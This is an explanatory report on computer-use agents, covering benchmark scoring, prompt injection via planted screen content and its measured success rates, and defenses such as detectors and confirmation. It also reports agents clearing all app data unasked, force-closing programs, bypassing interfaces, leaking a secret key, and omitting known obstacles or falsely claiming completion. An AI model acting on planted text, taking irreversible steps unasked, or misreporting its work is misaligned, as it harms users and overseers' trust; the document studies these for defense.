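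One task is to submit a travel expense claim. The agent has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, and match them with charges on a bank's website. The form also requires employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

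The makers avoided some of the original's problems by building their own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. The copies stay the same and don't block automated visitors, and a program can read their contents afterwards. Two people also completed each task, and the makers ran several agents on it to find faults in the scoring.

Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. In the expense task, one might concern the correct amount in a field and another a missing attachment. Once the agent has finished, programs check most of them, in any order. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose. These judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

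OSWorld 2.0 doesn't restrict agents to the graphical interface either. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, although it received only screenshots. Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent designed to use the mouse and keyboard for some parts of a task and a command line for others.

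### Full completion and partial score

With checkpoints, an agent gets both a success rate, which counts only tasks where it passes every checkpoint, and a partial score. The two can give very different impressions. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on both. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. On the tasks it didn't finish, it therefore earned about 43% of the credit on average:

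$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 0.43$$

It also cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task and had a partial score of 49.5%, five points lower, but completed 13.0% of tasks in full.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its success rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

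Scores rose quickly after June. The table gives both measures for some of the later results that Steel.dev lists, with Opus 4.8 for comparison.

| Agent | Success rate | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
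| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's makers |

Anthropic's changes make Fable 5.1's scores hard to compare with the others. XLANG Lab had complained about this problem in 2025, although Anthropic disclosed its changes. The highest success rate in the table without such changes is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Companies' own figures aren't necessarily inflated, however. Anthropic reported a partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5, and Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, measured 68.3%.

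Sai earned a partial score of 73% on OSWorld 2.0 but completed 28.3% of the tasks in full, so a person would have had to finish or correct nearly three quarters of them. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, mistook the partial score for a success rate and concluded that about three quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention.

The step limit also affects scores, as it did in AndroidWorld. Most of these runs allowed 500 steps. With 150, Opus 4.7's partial score was 20.3% instead of 49.1%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). GPT-5.5 lost less than three points under the same limit, partly because it sent several actions in each step.

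Agents have also become faster. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra reached its partial score of 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes for 65.7%. At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman told reporters that it could handle spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Forty minutes is less than half the median time of 1.6 hours for a person, although OpenAI left out the tasks that need the internet. But the human time is for completing the task, while Astra missed more than a quarter of the available credit, so a user who has to find and fix the missing part may not save much time.

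As of late November 2026, Steel.dev listed no OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI has tested both on its own staff's work, which is not limited to using screens. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A month earlier, in October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models at the time met 65% of the requirements on tasks such as graphic design and planning research.

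### What 318 steps do to a small error rate

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still fail most long tasks. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chances of completing a task of 30 steps and one of 318 steps are

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{318} \approx 0.04$$

To complete the longer task 74% of the time, the agent would have to cut its errors from one step in 100 to about one in 1,000.

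It could also correct its errors. If it still makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of the steps do lasting damage. Its chance of completing the longer task is then $0.999^{318}$, or about 73%, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

Opus 4.7 completed 78.0% of OSWorld's tasks, which took agents about 30 steps. Under this simple model, if length were the only difference, Opus 4.7 would complete about $0.78^{318/30}$, or 7%, of tasks with 318 steps. It completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks when it took one action at a time, so the drop from 78.0% is no larger than length alone would predict. The calculation is rough, since tasks vary in length and agents correct some of their mistakes.

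Within OSWorld 2.0, models also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in this comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

Task length doesn't fully explain how well agents perform, though. Among the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, agents did well on 11.1%, moderately on 44.4% and badly on 44.4%. These percentages fit a group of only nine tasks, so they are weak evidence, but they match what the makers observed in individual attempts. An agent may never manage to close a moving pop-up that a person can close in a second.

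### How the agents failed

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code. In the pop-up task, the agent has to book a hotel room while an advertisement drifts across the page. It finds the close button in the screenshot and chooses the right coordinates, but its loop of looking, thinking and acting is so slow that the advertisement has moved by the time the program carries out the click.

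More often, agents lost track of what the task required. In one task, the agent adds approved purchases to a spreadsheet while colleagues send messages that change the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to ignore these messages and keep to their original plan. In another task, a visa application, weaker agents submitted the form without evidence of the applicant's finances, when they should have asked the user for it.

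The purchase task also shows how avoiding the interface can cause errors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7, which used the visible program more, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. A later section covers the harm such shortcuts can cause.

Some tasks require specialist knowledge. In one, agents read an engineering drawing and build a support bracket in FreeCAD, a program for designing parts. They produced brackets that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

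Agents also forgot details over hundreds of steps. They kept many of them only in their own compressed reasoning, so an exact amount from an early receipt could be lost by the time they filled in the expense form. Scores were lowest on tasks that depended on such hidden state, including facts missing from the instructions and long lists that the agent had to keep up to date. *The GUI Is Not the State* found a similar weakness in world models.

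Most of these errors would have done less harm if the agents had checked their work. Every model devoted less than 7% of its effort to recovering from mistakes and fixing them, although the arithmetic above suggests that this is one of the most useful things an agent could do. In the expense task, agents read the rules and compared the bank charges, but then submitted claims with wrong fields or missing documents.

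This analysis covers models from the first half of 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at taking in new requirements during a task and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. These improvements address two of the failures described here, but OpenAI gives no breakdown of how Astra failed on OSWorld 2.0.

Newer models still have trouble judging whether they have finished. Artificial Analysis examined 400 attempts that lost points, and in 349 of them the agent said the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Agents can also fail to notice that they have finished. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tracks an agent's progress through a chain of subgoals, found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but also took more than 50 irrelevant steps.

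## How content on the screen can mislead an agent

AndroidWorld and OSWorld mostly test agents on screens that nobody has designed to deceive them. On a real phone or computer, much of the text comes from strangers, in product listings, posts, emails and advertisements. Some of them may want the agent to do something its user never asked for. Prompt injection means placing text or images where an agent will read them, so that it follows instructions from someone other than its user.

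### Why an agent can confuse a stranger with its user

The user's request, the agent's notes and the contents of the screen all reach the model in one prompt. The model has to infer from wording and context which parts it should obey. In the formula $a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$, only the goal $g$ comes from the user, but text in the observation $o_t$ can also change the action. If the agent copies a stranger's text into its record $m_t$, that text can keep influencing its actions after the screen has changed.

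A screenshot doesn't reliably show who wrote the text in it. A seller's product description, for example, may appear between the app's own buttons in the same font. People know from experience that a sentence in a review isn't a message from their phone, but a model has to work this out on every screen.

The agent acts with the user's logins, so a messaging app treats the agent's tap on "send" as the user's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that makes an agent forward a month of private messages to the attacker. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and affect any agent that reads it and follows the hidden instructions.

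### From pop-ups to ordinary content

In 2024, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang attacked computer-use agents with pop-up windows. Their experiments, and others from the same period, showed that irrelevant content on the screen could easily distract an agent. But *Hijacking JARVIS*, released in July 2025 by researchers at Tsinghua University, the phone maker Xiaomi and elsewhere, argues that such attacks are unrealistic on a phone. Most of the earlier work concerned websites, whereas on Android an attacker would usually need high system permissions to put a pop-up over another app or hide an element inside it.

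The researchers therefore asked what someone could do with no special access. In their threat model, which sets out what an attacker can and can't do, the user, the agent, the apps and Android are trustworthy. The attacker is a seller, an advertiser or another user of the app. They can publish through ordinary channels, such as a product description or a review, but can't change the app's code or anything Android controls. The attacker might try to make the agent buy something, share the user's photos or contacts, or install a malicious app.

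To test whether content on the screen can mislead an agent, researchers built AgentHazard, an Android app that uses the system's accessibility features to follow what is on the screen. When a chosen element appears, such as the title of a post, AgentHazard draws new text over it in a matching style and changes the accessibility tree to match. The agent receives the altered screen as if it were the real one, and a separate program records whether it takes the action the attacker wanted. With this method, the researchers don't have to edit each app's database or get a real post in front of the agent.

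The live test uses 58 AndroidWorld tasks in eight apps, with more than 500 attack scenarios. An offline test has 840 single-step tasks based on 210 screenshots from 14 commercial apps, including Twitter, YouTube and Spotify. The offline test fits the threat model better, because people chose screenshots where an outsider could have controlled some of the content. The live test includes an expense tracker and a notes app, where an outsider could seldom place text.

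### How often the content worked

The researchers tested seven agents, most of them with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The agents included M3A from the AndroidWorld experiments, its text-only counterpart T3A, and SeeAct, the web agent of Zheng and colleagues. Without an attack, the agents completed 25.9% of the tasks on average. The table shows the misleading rate, which is how often an agent followed the planted content, and the average drop in the success rate.

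| Planted content | Misleading rate | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A bare instruction | 9.8% | 3.9 points |
| An instruction linked to the user's task | 24.8% | 8.5 points |
| Text that people wrote for the particular task | 28.8% | 9.9 points |

The attacks in the middle row are the most worrying for ordinary users. A program generated them by combining an action with the purpose of the task, and they worked nearly as well as the ones people wrote. Because apps have a limited number of common functions, an attacker could guess what agents are likely to be doing in a shopping app, for example, and prepare text for each case with little effort.

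The handwritten content meant to make the agent stop early succeeded 43.1% of the time. Content meant to cause an unwanted tap succeeded 34.9% of the time, and content meant to make the agent leave the app or page succeeded only 8.5% of the time. Agents often tapped this last kind of content instead of leaving. The taps were harmless in the test, but on a real phone one could start a download.

Combining different kinds of content was even more effective. In a smaller test with 18 tasks, M3A followed at least some of the content in 15 of them (83.3%). Repeating the same content didn't help the attacker. The rate of unwanted taps fell from 38.9% with one copy to 33.3% with five, and the researchers suggest that repetition may have made the agent suspicious. But the difference is only one task, so it could easily be chance.

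### What made an agent easier to mislead

In the offline test, the researchers compared models that received the screen as text, as a picture, or as both. The table shows how often each kind of model was misled.

| Model | Text | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
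| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |

Screenshots helped the models on normal screens but made them easier to mislead. Given both screenshots and text, GPT-4o chose the right action in 70.9% of normal cases and 32.6% of attacked ones. With text alone, the figures were 62.5% and 40.4%. The researchers suspect that models accept information in images more readily than information in text. When AgentHazard changes both the image and the text, each also seems to confirm the other.

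Removing the screenshots is not a reliable defense, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more accurate under attack with both inputs (64.1%) than with text alone (63.1%). In the live test with GPT-4o, M3A and T3A both completed 45.8% of the tasks on normal screens. T3A followed the handwritten content less often than M3A (22.2% against 34.1%), but its success rate fell further (26.8 points against 19.6). Planted text can evidently make an agent fail without making it do exactly what the attacker intended.

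A weak agent can look safe when safety is measured by how much misleading content lowers its success rate. T3A with GPT-4o-mini completed only 10.0% of the normal tasks, so its success rate had little room to fall and barely changed. It still followed the handwritten content 25.7% of the time.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) later tested 22 agents on persuasive pop-ups, accidental interruptions and deliberately misleading content. Larger models tended to be safer, while agents that used less time and fewer tokens were often less safe. This trade-off matters particularly on phones, where small, fast models are attractive.

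### The agent that deleted every recipe

In one attempt, an agent did more damage than the planted text called for. The user had asked the agent, Aria UI with GPT-4o, to delete one recipe from the Broccoli app. AgentHazard put a message on the screen that the task was impossible. The agent concluded that the app was broken and tried to repair it by clearing all the app's data in the phone's settings, which deleted every recipe.

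The agent itself came up with the plan to delete; the text did not mention deleting anything. It could carry out the plan because the phone's settings are also screens with buttons. It took an irreversible step without asking the user first.

### Injection rates in the labs' own tests

In 2025, many security experts thought prompt injection had no solution in sight. Willison (2025) quoted Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In December, OpenAI acknowledged that it might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

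The attack success rates that Anthropic published in 2026 fell quickly. Its February system card, as reported by VentureBeat, gave a single attack a 17.8% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model was controlling a screen. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April card, lists 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview.

According to the September card, the attacker is Shade, an automated system from the security company Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts to improve its attacks. Shade practiced on the same 14 scenarios used in the test, then made 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 in all. The table covers models that reason before acting. Probes, an extra safeguard, check what the agent reads for planted instructions.

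| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | The same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

For comparison, VentureBeat reports that attacks broke through Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards, which match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Reasoning also seems to protect a model. When Opus 5 acted without reasoning, about 100 attempts (3.57%) succeeded, compared with five when it reasoned.

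A low attack success rate can reflect a weak attacker as well as a strong model. In Anthropic's similar test on coding tasks, a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic reports no such stronger attacker for screen control, so the 0.07% rate for Fable 5.1 could be much higher against one.

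Fixed collections of attacks have the same weakness. On a Gray Swan benchmark that mixes coding, tool use and screen control, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 tries. The figure is 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks. On the larger set, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, scored 9.2%, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. However, the attacks in this collection do not adapt to the model under test.

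OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content, so about one in 35 succeeded, but that figure isn't specific to controlling a screen. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but it too covers office work more generally.

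### From one attempt to two hundred

An attacker can try more than once, so a small rate per attempt can be misleading. Shade succeeded against Fable 5 in 2.50% of attempts. If every attempt had that same chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{10} \approx 0.22$$

If every attempt had a 2.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be $1 - 0.975^{200}$, or 99.4%. Shade should then have succeeded at least once in practically all of the 14 scenarios, but it did so in only six (43%), so the attempts can't all have had the same chance.

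The 70 successes came from those six scenarios, where 5.8% of attempts succeeded on average. In each of the other eight, all 200 of Shade's attempts failed. So persistence helps an attacker a lot in some situations and hardly at all in others, and a user can't tell from the average rate of 2.50% which situation they are in. A card that gives only the rate per attempt, or only the number of scenarios, leaves out this difference.

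Anthropic points out that most attackers would do worse than Shade, since they don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection with every attempt. But an attacker who sends the same email to many people needs only one attempt per person. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%, a thousand attacks would produce fewer than one success on average, but a million would produce about 700.

### What remains of AppAgent's claim

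AppAgent argues that tapping is safer because it needs no deep system integration, and this is still true for some risks. An agent limited to taps can't reach data that no screen displays, and Android's restrictions keep an outside attacker from altering the apps.

But prompt injection doesn't require deep integration either. Anyone who can publish a review or send a message can reach the agent, and Android can't detect that a stranger prompted the resulting taps. The deleted recipes show how much harm an agent can do by pressing ordinary buttons.

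Replacing the screen with function calls would not solve the problem, because an assistant that fetches email through an API still has to read what strangers wrote. The tests don't show that either route is consistently safer. When Fable 5.1 controlled a screen, 4.1% of Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded within 15 tries, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in other tool use. In the tests with Shade, the attack success rate was 9.26% in coding and 0.07% in screen control. However, a separate cybersecurity filter had diverted nearly all of the coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

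### Training against attacks

In June 2026, Google built computer use into its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, with several defenses. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen and use your computer* that Google trained the model on attacks, a method called adversarial training. Developers can also have the model ask for confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions and stop a task when it detects an injection. Google recommends combining these defenses with isolated machines and strict limits on access.

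The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that Google published no research or attack results to support its claim about adversarial training. *Hijacking JARVIS* tested the method on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers trained one version on normal screens and another on attacked screens paired with the correct answers, then tested both on tasks held back from training.

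| Training | Correct on normal screens | Correct under attack | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 23.0% | 27.9% |
| Normal screens | 49.5% | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Attacked screens | 50.8% | 30.0% | 33.0% |

Ordinary training made the model better at its tasks but much easier to mislead, perhaps because a model that has learned to find and tap whatever a sentence refers to will also do so when a stranger has planted the sentence on the screen. Adversarial training removed most of the added vulnerability, but the model still followed planted content more often than it had before any training.

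Anthropic's results suggest that larger models can do far better than this. Fable 5.1 reached 0.07% without the probes, and it answered about 90% of the requests itself. But the card doesn't separate the effect of training against attacks from the effect of the model being more capable in general.

### Detectors that stop the task

A detector looks for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. The researchers behind *Hijacking JARVIS* had GPT-4o-mini examine screenshots for suspicious content. It flagged 98.3% of screens with a pop-up, but only 37.9% of those on which AgentHazard had changed an ordinary element. It also flagged 10.3% of screens that nobody had touched. If those false alarms were independent, a detector that halts the task would interrupt about two thirds of harmless ten-screen tasks:

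$$1 - (1 - 0.103)^{10} \approx 0.66$$

Newer detectors are better, but how much they help depends on the setting. In Anthropic's coding test, probes cut the rate for Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. In screen control, they didn't change the rate for Fable 5.1 and lowered it for Fable 5 only from 2.50% to 1.93%.

The best result comes from combining probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, which Anthropic calls auto mode. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, and with auto mode none did. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would stop attacks designed to get past it.

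Google's detector scans screenshots for hidden instructions, but the company's developer guide, *Computer use*, lists it as opt-in, so users have it only if the app maker switches it on. Stopping the task when the detector is set off also gives some attackers what they want. A seller, for example, could benefit from placing text on a rival's page that sets off the detector and makes agents abandon the page.

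### Asking the user first

Asking the user to confirm would probably have saved the recipes, since few people would agree to clear an app's data to delete one entry. *Hijacking JARVIS* recommends asking before destructive actions but does not test how well this works.

An agent that has accepted a false explanation may misjudge which actions are sensitive. Google addressed this in its earlier Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model with a separate service that assessed each proposed action before it ran (Dataconomy, 2025). Developers could also require confirmation for actions such as purchases.

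Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions can't catch every attack. If an attack makes the agent stop early, the agent never reaches a sensitive action, so the user has nothing to approve. If a seller's text leads the agent to choose a worse product, the purchase may still look reasonable to the user, who may approve it.

*Hijacking JARVIS* also proposes that apps label each part of the screen with its source, so an agent could treat a notice from Android differently from a post. Exploring an app beforehand might help too, since an agent could note which areas contain other people's writing. The researchers did not test either idea, and labels would require app makers to cooperate.

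### Separate accounts and machines

The remaining defense assumes that some attacks will succeed and limits what they can reach, so it doesn't depend on the model recognizing them. An agent that compares flights can work in a browser on an isolated machine, without access to the user's email, saved cards or files. Planted text may still mislead the agent about a price, but the agent can't forward messages from an account it isn't logged in to.

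The tests described here measure how often an attack succeeds, so they don't show how much harm such limits prevent. Separation also helps less when the task requires private access, as when an agent that answers email needs the inbox that strangers write to. The user could still give the agent an account that can write drafts but not send them, and read each draft before sending it.

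## Harm without an attacker

An agent can destroy files or leak private data even when nobody has tampered with the screen. In the recipe case, a planted message misled the agent, but the agent chose on its own to clear the app's data, and an ordinary error message might have led to the same result. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, tests situations in which the user's request is harmless, there is no attacker, and the danger comes from how the agent acts. It also cites AutoElicit, a method that searches for the smallest changes to a task's instructions that make an agent behave harmfully. In other cases, the user wants something harmful done.

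### One tap can pay, send or delete

An agent's wrong tap takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it. Opening a menu, paying a bill and deleting an album can each take one tap, and in each case the program that carries out the agent's actions receives only a pair of coordinates. Few apps can undo a payment or a deletion. Some let the sender withdraw a message, but the recipient may already have read it. A developer who gives an assistant a set of functions to call can leave out the one that deletes an account, but an agent that operates the screen can reach every button its user can.

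In *OS-SPEAR*, Wu and colleagues define a set of forbidden states, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$, such as those that follow an irreversible deletion or a privacy leak. A safe agent has to stay out of them for the whole task:

$$s_t \notin \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \ldots, T$$

AndroidWorld and OSWorld mostly check only the final state, $s_T$. An agent could pass such a check even if it sent a message to the wrong person, deleted it from the chat and then sent it to the right one.

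Even very small error rates matter when the agent can't undo the damage. If one step in 10,000 did irreversible harm, a task of 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 in OSWorld 2.0, would have a 3% chance of causing some. Someone who gave the agent one such task every working day, 250 days a year, could expect about eight harmful steps a year.

### A message with a code in it

Lee, Hahm and colleagues released *MobileSafetyBench* in 2024 to test these risks on emulated Android phones. Its tasks use messaging, banking and other apps, and cover misuse, unintended side effects and some prompt injections. The benchmark has separate measures for whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it prevented harm.

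Suppose a user asks the agent to forward the latest message from their bank to a colleague. The user remembers a notice about opening hours, but a newer message has arrived with a one-time login code. The agent opens the messaging app, finds the newest message and has to decide what to do with it. Two separate scores would treat its options like this:

| What the agent does | Goal achieved | Harm prevented |
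|---|---|---|
| Forwards the message with the code | Yes, as worded | No |
| Refuses because of the code | No | Yes |
| Tells the user about the code and waits | Not yet | Yes |
| Gets lost in the wrong app | No | Yes |

If the benchmark scored only task completion, the first agent would rank highest, and if it scored only safety, the last agent would score as well as the third despite never noticing the code. The benchmark therefore also needs low-risk tasks, such as forwarding a message with nothing private in it, to distinguish careful agents from incapable ones.

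Agents built on the leading models of 2024 often failed to prevent harm. Lee, Hahm and colleagues tried a prompt that told the agent to consider safety before choosing an action. It made the agents safer, but not enough for users to trust them. Those models are now long out of date, but the difficulty in the example remains, because an agent can follow the user's instruction perfectly and still do something the user would have stopped.

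### When the user asks for something harmful

*OS-Harm* (2025) is roughly the desktop counterpart of *MobileSafetyBench*. Its 150 tasks use OSWorld's virtual computers and involve programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. In some tasks, the user deliberately asks for help with something like fraud or harassment. Others contain prompt injections. In the rest, the request is harmless and nobody interferes, so any harm comes from the agent's own mistakes.

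A language model reads the record of each attempt and judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it acted safely. The researchers compared its judgments with people's using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The judge scored 0.76 on task completion and 0.79 on safety, which is good enough for broad comparisons between models but not for distinguishing models with similar results.

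All the models tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out many of the harmful requests directly. They took unsafe actions only occasionally when the request was harmless. But most people's requests are harmless, so even a low rate could account for much of the harm in everyday use.

Newer models seem to handle harmful requests better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when a user asks it, as an agent, to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud. Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement doesn't come simply from refusing more often. OpenAI also reports gains in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. These are OpenAI's comparisons with its own earlier model, and they don't show how Astra would do on *OS-Harm*.

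### Side effects that the score leaves out

OSWorld 2.0 includes safety checks in some of its tasks because an agent can do serious damage without lowering its score. One check plants fake passwords or keys and looks for them in whatever the agent publishes. Others look for damaged documents, a nearly full disk, or unsafe programs left running. The remaining four checks concern permissions, such as whether the agent gave a user account extra powers or bypassed an app's restrictions.

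In one task, the agent had to upload a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It uploaded the project, but in doing so it also published a file containing a secret key. This is much like forwarding the bank's code, since the user did ask the agent to upload the project.

In another task, the agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space. It still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing job, and the disk filled up. Reading the screen more accurately would not have helped, because the agent had already seen how little space was left.

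*OSWorld 2.0* also reports how often two models used questionable methods, whether or not they caused damage. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 108 for each model. A task can appear in more than one row.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden browser data | 14 | 14 |
| Read an app's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| Changed the system's setup | 6 | 35 |
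| Forced a program to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an app's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a hidden API instead of the screen | 6 | 3 |
| Reused login credentials | 7 | 5 |

The last five rows are ways of bypassing the visible interface. Without duplicates, they affected 27 of GPT-5.5's tasks and 45 of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7's higher count is surprising because it relied more on the mouse and keyboard for its ordinary work. The difference comes almost entirely from changes to the system's setup.

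These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 may use code, and changing the system's setup could be harmless. Forcing a program to close is harder to justify. When an unexpected prompt appeared, one agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. This does no harm on a test machine, but a person could lose an hour of unsaved work in another window.

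According to *OSWorld 2.0*, this behavior appeared mainly when an agent ran into an obstacle. The agents looked for a way around it, where a careful assistant would have stopped to ask for help. Training may contribute, because an agent that practices on disposable machines and is rewarded only for finishing the task has little reason to learn that closing somebody's document is harmful.

### Checking the action before it happens

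In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), Ning and colleagues study actions that depart from what the user wanted, which they call misaligned actions. These may result from an attack or from the agent's own faulty reasoning. The researchers' system looks for misaligned actions before they run. When it finds one, it gives the agent feedback on what is wrong so that the agent can choose again and continue the task.

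Comparing an agent's action with the user's request is a sensible way to handle harm without an attacker, because the check doesn't depend on why the agent went wrong. Clearing all of an app's data is a poor match for "delete one recipe", whether the agent followed a planted message or misread the screen.

Many actions in a long task could need this kind of correction. OSWorld 2.0 used GPT-5.5 to label the behavior in every attempt, and people checked the labels. Opus 4.7 drifted from its plan or goal in 58 of 108 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 52. The drift label covers losing one of the user's conditions, working on the wrong file, and following an inconsistent plan.

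But comparing an action with the request can't catch everything. Forwarding the bank's message and uploading the whole software project both match the user's words exactly. To stop those actions, the checker has to work out what the user would have said on seeing the code or the key, which is harder. The check also has to run before the action, so it delays every step it examines.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

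If the agent can't finish a task, it can still limit the damage by saying so. Suppose a user asks it to update 40 customer records, and the file for one customer is missing. If the agent names the missing file in its report, the user can fix the problem quickly. If it updates the other 39 and reports that the work is done, the user may learn about the missing file only when the customer complains.

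OpenAI found in November 2026 that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The word "known" excludes cases in which the model failed to notice the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

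OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models more often failed to tell users about obstacles, such as a missing file, in two tests. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions there, but they don't remove the tendency from the model.

Failing to mention an obstacle misleads the user, but calling every such omission "deception" may imply too much intent. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary of a long session can leave out details, such as why a fix failed, so an agent working from these summaries may no longer have a record of the obstacle.

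Other models also give incomplete reports. OSWorld 2.0 gave 90 of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts and 86 of Opus 4.7's a label that covers stopping too early, wrongly claiming to be done, and not checking the result properly. Step or time limits substantially constrained GPT-5.5 in only one attempt, so it nearly always stopped on its own.

Mowshowitz doubts that unchanged scores on the other tests mean unchanged safety. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than on a user's computer. Its improved conduct in the simulated workplace may partly reflect this. There is less reason to doubt the omissions, since a model trying to look good would presumably have avoided them.

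### What each screenshot carries

A GUI agent can expose private data without making any mistake. An assistant that requests Friday's appointments through a calendar's API may receive only those appointments. A screenshot of the same calendar also includes whatever else is on the screen, such as a colleague's medical appointment or a message notification. If the model runs on a company's server, the whole screenshot leaves the device.

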